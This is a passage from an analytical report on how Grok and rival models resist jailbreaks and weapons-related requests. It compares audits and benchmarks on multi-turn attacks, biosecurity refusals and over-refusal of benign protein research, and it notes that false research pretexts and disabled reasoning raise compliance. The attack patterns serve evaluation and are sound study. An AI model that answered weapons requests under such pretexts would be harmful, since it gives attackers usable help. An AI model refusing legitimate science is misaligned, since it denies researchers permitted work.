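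NeuralTrust reported in July 2025 that jailbreaks spread over several messages succeeded against Grok 4 in 67% of attempts to get help with petrol bombs, 50% with methamphetamine and 30% with toxins or chemical weapons, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*.

The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, shows how weapons could be tested separately from other subjects. It has 24 prompts for each of 11 types of harm, one of which is indiscriminate weapons. Maple and colleagues sent each prompt first in its plain form and then with jailbreaks added, to measure the jailbreaks' effect. Across eight openly downloadable models, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, and weapons had one of the largest increases. Even with 24 prompts on weapons, a model that refused all of them could still have an underlying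 answer rate of up to 14%, using the same kind of 95% interval as before.

### Commercial interests and the value of fixed tests

The firms had a commercial interest in finding problems, because a frightening result for a famous model in the week of its release is good publicity. SplxAI used its report to advertise the software that produced its hardened prompt. In its audit of Grok 3, Holistic AI recommends its own platform and invites readers to book a demonstration. Adversa AI also sells a red-teaming platform.

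Press coverage helped to publicise security firms' audits but provided little independent evidence that their figures were right. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* accurately reported SplxAI's scores, including the improvement with a system prompt, but did not repeat the tests. Holistic AI gave its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fortune as an exclusive.

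However, the firms had no obvious reason to single out xAI. Holistic AI gave Claude and o1 perfect scores on its jailbreaks, and SPLX called GPT-5's default safety "shockingly low". Companies with security products to sell are also not the only ones to report poor results for Grok. A year later, the research organisation FAR.AI compared four models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and Grok 4.5 was one of the two weaker models.

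Commercial interest is more likely to have affected how the firms designed and presented the audits than the responses they recorded. A firm can choose attacks it expects to work, define "unsafe" broadly, or lead with the most alarming configuration. SplxAI's report has "Total Safety Failure" in its title, a phrase that describes Grok 4 without a system prompt, but it gives the model a near-perfect safety score with a basic system prompt.

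On 9 March, eight months after Promptfoo's audit, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying the company. The purchase would make one of xAI's main rivals the owner of a firm that had tested Grok. This is no reason to reject the earlier results, but readers will have more reason to want an independent check of any future comparison by Promptfoo between Grok and OpenAI's models.

Despite these problems, a fixed set of prompts allows a much fairer comparison than screenshots do. Between 5 February and 14 March 2025, Holistic AI published results from the same 37 jailbreaks for DeepSeek R1, o1, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. It counted blocked attempts as well as successful ones, and it could not choose a harder set for xAI after seeing how the other models had done. The prompts may still have suited some models better than others, but a gap between 1 and 37 blocked attempts is difficult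 to dismiss. Rerunning the prompts after an update would also show whether a developer had fixed the problem, at least for those attacks.

Outsiders can make full use of an audit only if they have its prompts. Holistic AI drew some of its jailbreaks from a private collection, so other researchers could not repeat the whole test. Chao and colleagues identified private prompts as a common problem in jailbreak research, along with private code and commercial models that keep changing. Promptfoo's testing software is open source, which makes its method easier to examine.

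People can misuse published jailbreaks, and developers can patch them individually without making the model safer in general. As a compromise, Maple and colleagues withheld the attack prompts from the public but kept the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to examine. The firms that tested Grok could have done the same, and an independent reviewer could then have counted the weapons prompts and checked Grok's answers.

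## Comparisons of Grok with other models on the same tests

In early 2025, Holistic AI tested Grok 3 and OpenAI's o1 with 37 jailbreaks and found Grok 3 much easier to attack. In 2026, other groups ran larger comparisons that included newer versions of Grok, and three of the comparisons dealt only with biology.

Testing models on the same prompts helps show whether a failure is specific to Grok. Suppose Grok answers 30% of a set of hazardous requests. If every other leading model also answers about 30%, the problem is industry-wide, or the requests may be too mild to deserve a refusal. If the others answer only 5%, xAI's safeguards are weaker than its rivals'.

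The tests should also use the same harness, which is the software that sends each task to a model, gives it any tools it needs and records what it does. A harness may add a system prompt, and SplxAI's audit showed how much a system prompt alone can change a score. Even with identical prompts and harnesses, the comparisons measure each company's whole API service, including any filters, not just the model.

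### Attacks over several messages

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, compared 15 closed models (models the public cannot download) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Grok 4.1 Fast counted as two of the 15 because Cisco tested it with its reasoning mode on and off.

Each model received 2,006 single prompts, making 30,090 in total. Cisco also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt after each reply. The table gives the attack success rates for ten of the models.

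| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

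The other five models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, had much lower rates in conversations, between 12% and 14%. Grok with reasoning off was the easiest model to attack in conversations, and it did badly against all five of Cisco's main strategies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did almost as badly. On single prompts, two of Amazon's Nova models had rates nearly twice as high as Grok's.

Grok's failure rate was 34% on single prompts and 88% in conversations, but the length of the conversations may not fully explain the difference. Amazon's three models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, which would be strange if the conversations were just more persistent versions of the same requests. The two sets of attacks probably differed in content as well as length, so comparing models within one column is safer than comparing the two columns.

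The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret because Cisco changed only that setting between tests. If Cisco divided its attacks evenly, each version of Grok faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. Attacks within a conversation are not independent, but even if each conversation counts as one attempt, the 95% intervals are roughly 82% to 95% with reasoning off and 34% to 53% with it on. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

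Conley and Chang did not establish why reasoning helped. It may let the model detect where a conversation is heading, and xAI had found that Grok 4 went through its refusal policy while reasoning. A customer who turns reasoning off to get faster answers may also get a much less safe model. The Cisco researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed this difference, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026).

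The 88.3% figure is weak evidence about weapons in particular, because Cisco's prompts covered many kinds of content, such as hate speech, profanity, specialised advice, murder and bomb threats. Conley and Chang gave no separate rate for chemical or biological weapons. Across all 15 models, 61% of the attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 4% of those about bomb threats. Most categories had only about five attacks per model, so one success could change a model's rate in a category by about 20 percentage points.

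Cisco also chose many of its prompts because they were difficult, and it tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. It also had a commercial interest, since the research was meant to inform AI Defense, a security product it sells.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's test of chemical, biological and cyber attacks, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave way, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack. In both comparisons, xAI's and Google's models were worse at resisting a determined attacker than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

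### Direct requests about dangerous biology

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest test of direct requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sent 542 prompts to 52 models, with no jailbreaks or follow-up messages.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts. They intended models to refuse 398 of them: 249 on narrow subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 149 on research with a notable potential for misuse. The other 144 were harmless, though many were on subjects close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio sent each prompt ten times. Unless the API blocked the request, three AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. Responses that did were counted as answers even if they included a warning.

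Grok did fairly well at refusing direct requests about dangerous biology, which models across the industry commonly answered. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the hazardous prompts in May 2026, more than most models, and Grok 4.1 Fast refused 77.3% with reasoning on. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4%. The best four Claude models refused between 94% and 96%, while three models from the French company Mistral refused about 10% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%.

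It also answered more than 95% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most hazardous prompts, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones.

SecureBio repeated the test on four models on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
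| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Grok's decline is equivalent to answering about 127 of the 398 hazardous prompts instead of 79. Gemini overtook it during the same period. The models kept the same names, so a customer would have had no obvious sign that their safeguards had changed. Marshall and colleagues found that API filters accounted for a different share of the refusals in July, especially for Gemini, but they did not establish what caused Grok's decline. Because results can change this much, a difference of a few points between models tested weeks apart means very little.

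One company's refusals can also provide only limited protection when other models answer the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, so somebody whom Grok refused could have asked DeepSeek. DeepSeek's answers may have been worse, but Marshall and colleagues did not check whether any model's answers were accurate. They also found that using Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alongside GPT-5.5 increased the number of questions answered by 9.3%, since the three models refused somewhat different questions.

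Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving, which fund biosecurity work, paid for the research, and several AI companies helped pay for the test's development. SecureBio did not name the companies but reported that the funders had no role in writing the prompts or analysing the results.

A smaller study, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models refuse too much ordinary science. The researchers gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts in matched sets of three, and tried each prompt five times. Within each set, the task stayed the same but the protein's source was benign, borderline or "dual-use", meaning that research on it could serve good or bad ends.

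They also wrote 15 prompts plainly aimed at making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose, and tried each one five times. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 attempts. So did GPT-5.5, four Claude models and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, refused only one attempt out of 75. But repeating 15 prompts five times is less informative than trying 75 different ones. If only the 15 prompts count as independent, Grok's result is compatible with it answering up to 22% of such prompts.

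On the matched prompts, Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model distinguished the dual-use proteins from the benign ones. They used Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on the benign prompts. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and 3.0% respectively, so

J = 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787

This was the highest score of any model. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every dual-use prompt but also 76.6% of the benign ones, so it scored 0.234. Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of both kinds and scored 0.038.

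Grok's score shows that it responded to the difference in risk, but even a high J does not prove that a model made the right decisions about what to refuse. The dual-use prompts described legitimate research, so a biologist might reasonably object to Grok refusing four-fifths of them.

Neither study tested requests for help with nerve agents, the subject of the most serious reports about Grok in 2025. Marshall and colleagues suggested that their method might extend to chemical risks, but a model that refuses requests about dangerous biology could still answer questions about chemical weapons.

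### Hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research

LatchBio, a San Francisco company that builds biology tests for AI, and another firm, American Wetware, developed a benchmark for cases where a person with bad intentions doesn't state them. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 46 hazardous tasks that look like normal research and 61 routine tasks adapted from published work.

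In the hazardous tasks, the danger is hidden in attached scientific data, so the model has to examine the files to find it. The routine tasks are legitimate but often contain alarming words, such as the name of a toxin. A filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary will tend to block the routine tasks and miss the hazardous ones.

The first results, published in July 2026, covered 16 combinations of model and harness. LatchBio ran every task three times with each combination, for a total of 5,136 runs. Refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the routine ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The two rates were closely correlated (r = 0.91), and models that refused more of the hazardous tasks were mostly refusing more tasks of both kinds.

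Wintermute and colleagues tested several models, including Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.20, and reported that Grok and GPT-5.5 refused about 13% of the hazardous tasks. When asked to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, these models correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6%. Grok 4.20 had refused every plainly harmful prompt in Weidener and colleagues' study, so a model can be very reliable when the harm is obvious and still miss most hazards that take some investigation to find.

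Grok 4.6 did much better. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the model refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. LatchBio wrote in its own account the same day that Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested to exceed 50% on both measures, whichever harness it used.

According to xAI, LatchBio combined the two rates using their harmonic mean. If a is the share of hazardous tasks refused and b is the share of routine tasks completed, the harmonic mean is

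2ab / (a + b)

For Grok 4.6, this gives

2 × 0.592 × 0.648 / (0.592 + 0.648) = 0.619

or about 62%. xAI reported an average of 62.1% across the harnesses, weighted by the number of trials, which probably accounts for the small difference.

A model that refuses everything has a = 1 and b = 0, which makes the numerator and the score zero. A model that answers everything also scores zero. An ordinary average would give both models 50%, although the first is useless to a biologist and the second has no safeguards. The harmonic mean also penalises less extreme imbalances. A model that refused 62% of the hazardous tasks and completed 26% of the routine ones would score 37%, compared with 44% under an ordinary average.

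LatchBio described its score as a "weighted sum", which is a different calculation. Grok's published figure is consistent with either description, because its two rates are so similar that their ordinary average is also 62%. The choice of calculation could still affect other models' scores, and therefore how far ahead Grok appears.

Grok 4.6 failed to refuse 40.8% of the hazardous tasks, or about 19 of the 46. The benchmark counts any attempt at an answer as acceptance, even if the answer is wrong, so these responses did not necessarily provide dangerous help. Grok also failed to complete about a third of the routine tasks. With only 46 hazardous tasks, a 95% interval for its refusal rate runs from roughly 45% to 73%, so it might refuse no more than half of a new set of similar tasks.

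xAI claimed that Grok 4.6 refused dangerous requests more reliably than any other leading model tested. That is doubtful if it refers to the refusal rate alone. In the July results, Claude Opus models refused up to 62% of the hazardous tasks, slightly more than Grok 4.6 did later. They also refused far more routine work, so Grok's advantage lies in the combination of the two rates.

LatchBio attributed Grok's result mainly to the model's reasoning. Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, whereas other companies' models relied heavily on filters in the API. In one task, Grok identified a mismatch between the harmless purpose stated in the request and the attached file, and refused. Refusal based on reasoning is more promising than a filter that reacts to words, but it may depend on how much reasoning the customer allows, and LatchBio generally tested models at their highest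 effort setting. Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast give some reason to expect a lower refusal rate with less reasoning, although the two tests are very different.

### What is known about the improvement in Grok 4.6

LatchBio had tested earlier versions of Grok 4.6 and called the new result a significant improvement. It did not give the earlier scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The nearest published comparison is the July figure of about 13% for older Grok models.

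Neither LatchBio nor xAI explained what had changed. xAI described its safeguards only in general terms, as a combination of refusal training, filters, behavioural controls and monitoring after release. The model itself made nearly all the refusals, so a new filter is unlikely to explain the change. LatchBio called the version it tested a "checkpoint", which normally means a version of a model saved during training, so xAI may have trained Grok further. xAI could also have changed the model's standing instructions.

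Further training would be useful if it taught Grok to inspect files and recognise hazards in general. Training on LatchBio's tasks or close copies of them would be less useful, because Grok might then do worse on unfamiliar ones. LatchBio restricts access to the full set of 107 tasks, and neither company disclosed whether xAI had seen them.

xAI called the analysis "independent", but neither company reported who had paid for it or what access xAI had given. LatchBio wrote that it had tested the version xAI was then serving to users, which suggests ordinary access through the API without ruling out a special arrangement. xAI evidently knew the results before they became public, because it published its own discussion of them on the same day.

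LatchBio also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. In a June job advertisement, *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), the company said that leading AI developers use its benchmarks to evaluate and train their models. This is not evidence that xAI paid for the Grok 4.6 test, and LatchBio's earlier paper had reported poor results for Grok and its competitors alike. But readers cannot judge how independent the result is without knowing the terms of the test. It would also help to have the scores for the earlier versions of Grok 4.6 and a repeat of the test by another organisation, using new tasks that no developer had seen.

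## Whether the answers could help someone make a weapon

The tests described so far mostly counted how often Grok answered, without checking whether the answers were right. A model can therefore do badly on these tests even if its answers wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

To help someone make a weapon, an answer has to be correct, or close enough for the reader to spot and fix the errors. It also has to add something to what the reader could find elsewhere. The reader then needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid arrest and accidental poisoning. If someone would have failed anyway for lack of materials, even perfect instructions don't change the outcome.

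Accuracy is especially doubtful when the tester used a jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbroken models often answered less accurately, with losses ranging from almost nothing to 92% on mathematics questions. The study did not test Grok, but if the same applies to it, we can't tell how much of the text was useless in the unsafe responses Holistic AI got from 90% of its jailbreaks on Grok 4.

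### LBC's test and what the specialists thought

In January 2026 the British radio station LBC tested Grok and asked specialists in chemical weapons about the results. Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* that in less than five minutes Grok explained how to make ricin, chlorine gas and nitrogen mustard, and gave information about turning anthrax into a weapon. LBC tried to get the same results from other popular chatbots, but their safeguards prevented it.

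Grok treated certain details as restricted and tried to steer the conversation towards safer topics, but Henrys called the safeguards surprisingly easy to bypass. The result is therefore closer to a jailbreak than to an answered direct request. The evidence on anthrax is weaker than the rest, because Henrys quotes only one reply on it, a partial refusal. The reply refers back to earlier discussions of ricin and another toxin, so the anthrax request evidently came partway through a conversation.

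Henrys did not name the version of Grok or the other chatbots, or give the number of attempts on each. The substances also vary widely. Chlorine, for example, is a common industrial chemical covered in any encyclopaedia, so the names alone are a poor guide to how serious the answers were.

LBC got an outside opinion on the content, but nobody had published one for the 2025 transcripts. Experts told the station that Grok's guidance on ricin could cause serious harm, including accidental poisoning of the person following it. This does not necessarily mean that the guidance would produce a working weapon.

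Three specialists commented by name, and they disagreed about how much difference Grok's answers made. Lennie Phillips, a senior research fellow at the defence think tank RUSI, had investigated chemical attacks in Syria for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. He thought Grok could widen the pool of possible users because it could "take away the mystery of lab work" for people who had assumed they would need special facilities. He also worried that such people would be harder to catch, because the answers covered the mistakes that usually expose them.

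James Milnes, the former Ministry of Defence and NATO specialist, was less alarmed. He pointed to the constraints of intent, materials and competence, and said most of the underlying knowledge had been available for years in open literature, training and online sources. Alexander Ghionis, who studies AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, thought fluent, confident text could make a complicated plan feel achievable much faster than it made the plan actually achievable.

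These views are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Suppose N people try to make a weapon, a fraction s of them would succeed if nobody intervened, and the authorities stop a fraction d of those in time. The number of weapons is then roughly

N × s × (1 − d)

Milnes was mainly talking about s, while Phillips was talking about N and d. Even if Grok doesn't change anyone's competence, more attempts and fewer arrests would mean more weapons. But the people a chatbot encourages to try are probably less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If two out of 100 people would succeed, adding another 100 with a success rate of one in 500 raises the expected number of successes only from 2 to 2.2, before any arrests. Ghionis's point suggests that much of the increase in N could come from these less capable people. Their attempts could still injure them or their neighbours.

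Phillips mentioned specific things in Grok's answers, so he had presumably read at least some of them. RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* quotes his remarks but adds no technical assessment. Milnes and Ghionis commented on AI in general, and it is unclear how much of the material they had seen.

LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*, published later in 2026, made a stronger claim about LBC's own test, that the instructions went beyond what search engines can find. Henrys's article does not describe a comparison with search engines, and Milnes's remarks suggest that the instructions did not go beyond them.

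### Comparing answers with a web search

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, did make such a comparison in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, and released the first results on 1 July 2026. The accompanying press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), describes a pilot in which 27 models received almost 2,500 requests in total, based on real terrorist use cases. Each request was a single message in English. The testers used no jailbreaks and did not follow up after a refusal.

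For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in about the same time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded how far the model's response went beyond the search results. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help that a search would not easily have provided.

Models fully refused 57% of the requests. The most common other response, at 15% of the total, opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. If no full refusal gave any help, roughly a quarter of the 43% that were not full refusals offered nothing useful beyond what a web search would. A test that counted only refusals would have treated those responses as failures too.

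Two of the 27 models were copies of downloadable models that had been altered to remove their safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the overall rate of usable help would still be about 28%, down from a third, assuming that every model received the same number of requests and that all the help these two gave was usable.

Grok scored lowest of the four closed models in the pilot. LBC reported that Grok scored 83 out of 100, ChatGPT 86, Gemini 90 and Claude 98. The scores are not simply refusal rates, since Claude fully refused 89% of requests.

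The gap between Grok and ChatGPT is too small to mean much. Each model received about 90 requests, so if the score were a simple percentage, the 95% margin of error around Grok's 83 would be about eight points either way. The gap between Grok and Claude is harder to explain by chance, but the comparison was unequal because the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting for the other models. A light setting may involve little reasoning, and in Cisco's tests Grok 4.1 Fast was much easier to attack with its reasoning off.

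The pilot provides little information about Grok and chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism reported that, across all 27 models, the refusal rate was around 80% for explosives but only about a third for improvised chemical weapons. It did not give Grok's own figures for these subjects, and they would not be very informative, because 90 requests spread over 26 types of misuse leaves only three or four of each type.

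Tech Against Terrorism also checked whether answers about weapons were accurate. It found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine models gave accurate instructions that a person could act on, including some for explosives. The organisation did not identify these models, so Grok may or may not have been among them.

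The organisation calls the extra help "uplift", but it graded only texts. Its comparison can show that a response contains more than a search would find, but not that someone with the response would get further than someone with the search results.

### The stated purpose of a request

In the pilot, Tech Against Terrorism also varied the reason given for the request. Models complied 17% of the time when the user expressed an intention to cause harm and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. If Tech Against Terrorism divided its requests evenly between the stated purposes, each rate is based on about 800 responses, and a 25-percentage-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

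A model can reasonably give some weight to a user's stated purpose, as a human expert would and as xAI's policy for Grok 4 required. But the model usually can't check the claim, a terrorist has good reason to lie, and the instructions are equally useful to an attacker whatever purpose they stated. The 42% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often a terrorist would succeed in getting them than the 17% figure, which applies only to someone who is honest about their purpose.

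Some requests in the individual user's July 2025 test of Grok 4 came with an educational excuse. The pilot's result suggests that the excuse may well have helped, but it does not show how much it helped with Grok 4.

Tech Against Terrorism repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026, with 627 requests and 134 ranked models. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed to be safety researchers, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Both rates are much lower than in the pilot, but the drop may not mean that models improved over the summer, because the organisation had changed the requests and the selection of models.

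LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that only two models passed, both from Anthropic. If the ranking included a Grok model, it did not pass, but the coverage gives no score for Grok. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. It also noted that the October scores reflect whether a model supplied the requested material, not whether anyone could use it.

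### The argument that the information is already online

Milnes's point about open literature is a common reply to tests like these. If a determined person could find the same instructions with a search engine, a chatbot that provides them does little additional harm. xAI's draft framework made a similar allowance for information that is easy to find.

A general explanation of how a nerve agent affects the body is in many textbooks, so a model that repeats it gives an attacker almost no help. Every part of a complete production method may also be public, but finding the parts, judging which sources are reliable and fitting them together takes time and some expertise. The pilot's results suggest that the argument that the information is easy to find holds for only some answers, since about a third of all responses contained more than the search had found in a similar time.

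Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, made two further replies in his interview with LBC. He said that information on the internet takes a very long time to collect and cannot answer questions, while a chatbot acts as a free coach. He also said that a chatbot can generate a document that could otherwise put its owner in prison. This legal point is a good reason for a company to refuse, but it does not show that the document would help anyone make a weapon.

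The value of saving time is also uncertain. Someone who has planned an attack for a year may not care whether the reading takes an afternoon or a month, but an impulsive person might abandon the plan after a month of frustrating research.

Pointing to the open literature is a weaker answer to Phillips's concern about detection, because a chemistry textbook may contain facts about a substance but is less likely to explain how an amateur can avoid attention. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused most requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, which includes avoiding detection. A safeguard designed mainly to block recipes could miss advice of this kind.

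### A laboratory trial with novices

Hadley's claim about a free coach is partly about what people can do with a chatbot, which researchers can test directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

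The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks based on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

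Access to AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. Both rates were far below what people had expected.

| Share completing the core sequence | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
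| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The specialists and forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Their mistake is a reason for some caution about any expert's impression of how much a chatbot would help a novice, including the impressions LBC collected.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

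Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect. AI most likely gave these novices a modest advantage, especially in getting started.

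The participants' experience also partly explains why a fluent answer may not lead to a successful experiment. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and people with little training had trouble recognising the errors. The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, so they used the models much as Hadley describes. But heavier users were not detectably more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone carry out a delicate procedure teaches more than reading about it.

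The trial also provides some support for Ghionis's view. As it went on, the people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial is limited as evidence about Grok because participants could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but not xAI. The models had their safety classifiers switched off, which suited a test of capability but means that the results are not evidence about refusals. Participants got access to the newest models in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, and later models may help more. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

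The finding that high test scores did not lead to much laboratory success may still be relevant to Grok. xAI later published Grok 4's scores on written biology and chemistry tests, and a high score on such a test could overstate what a novice would achieve with the model. A trained scientist might gain more, because they could spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

The trial was also about biology, while the most serious reports about Grok concerned chemical weapons. A result from one field may be a poor guide to the other. Producing a virus requires patient work with living cells, whereas chemical weapons have different practical problems, and some improvised ones may require less skill.

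The trial provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, which removed some of the main obstacles that Milnes described. A novice working alone would probably do worse than these participants. But a chatbot might also help a novice find materials or avoid suspicion, as Phillips feared, and the trial did not test this.

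## How xAI responded to the reports

xAI's policy was to refuse requests for help with weapons, so the answers described in the reports were a problem for the company to fix, even if they would not have helped anyone make a weapon. xAI said almost nothing publicly about the reports, and most of the evidence about its fixes comes from the people who had reported the problems.

| Report | xAI's public response on weapons | Change that testers noticed | Who checked it |
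|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | None reported | New safeguards that Ekenstam could partly get round | Ekenstam |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | None reported | Simple filters that did not stop the tester's methods | The tester |
| Grok, January 2026 | An automated email | None reported | Apparently nobody |

### New safeguards on Grok 3

Ekenstam and the others trying to reach xAI wanted it to stop Grok from giving some of its answers, or to switch the model off temporarily. At first they seem to have had little success. According to The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’*, the user who posted the conversation about drugs and nerve gas complained that the Grok team was ignoring private messages, and decided to make the subject trend on X instead.

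xAI did respond once the posts had spread. Ekenstam, who found the company "very responsive", wrote that the new triggers seemed to be working but that he could still get round some of them, as VentureBeat reported. By "triggers" he probably meant words or subjects that now set off a refusal. The OECD monitor's note on a French article of 3 March also mentions a "partial mitigation by xAI", which suggests that the change came within about a week of his posts.

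Ekenstam is the only person known to have retested Grok 3 after the change. Some coverage went further than he did, saying the model had stopped giving instructions for chemical weapons, but described no test.

xAI had already listed filters in its February draft framework, *RMF Draft* (2025), where it also wrote that it intended to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release. The draft covered only future models, but xAI had described this obvious safeguard before the launch and apparently added or strengthened something similar only after people outside the company complained.

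xAI was much more open about another problem with Grok 3 that same week. Users had found a line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied publicly that the company had "immediately reverted it", according to Fortune (2025). He blamed a recent recruit from OpenAI who had not asked for confirmation before making the change.

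Outsiders could check that fix by reading the prompt, which xAI left open to users, but they had no similar way to inspect a new filter. Babuschkin's explanation implies that one employee could rewrite the prompt without approval, which is worrying if the prompt is also supposed to stop Grok from helping with weapons.

### Filters on Grok 4

The user who tested Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July noticed the new filters by 15 July, so xAI had acted within five days of the first test. It may not have been reacting to that user's report. SplxAI had published its audit on 14 July, other people were also posting about Grok 4, and xAI could already have been planning the filters.

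The tester described the filters as rudimentary and keyword-based. Such filters are quick to add, but they match words without assessing what the user is requesting. However, the tester could not see how the filters worked and inferred their type from Grok's behaviour.

On 16 July the tester spoke briefly to a member of xAI's safety staff and gave them more information. The tester reported no further change that same day, which rules out only an immediate visible fix. The tester's account has no later update, so it doesn't show whether xAI acted on the information.

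A comment under the account said, without giving a source, that xAI had intended its classifiers to catch these requests but that they worked badly. If that is right, the July failures came from a faulty safeguard rather than a decision to do without one, though users could get the answers either way.

xAI published a statement, which Willison quoted, saying it had "immediately investigated & mitigated" two problems with Grok 4. When users asked for the model's surname, it searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", and when they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording, and Willison linked to the edit. The statement did not mention nerve agents, drugs or self-harm.

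### The dispute over the missing safety report

xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at two rival companies criticised it for this in the middle of July. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible". He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

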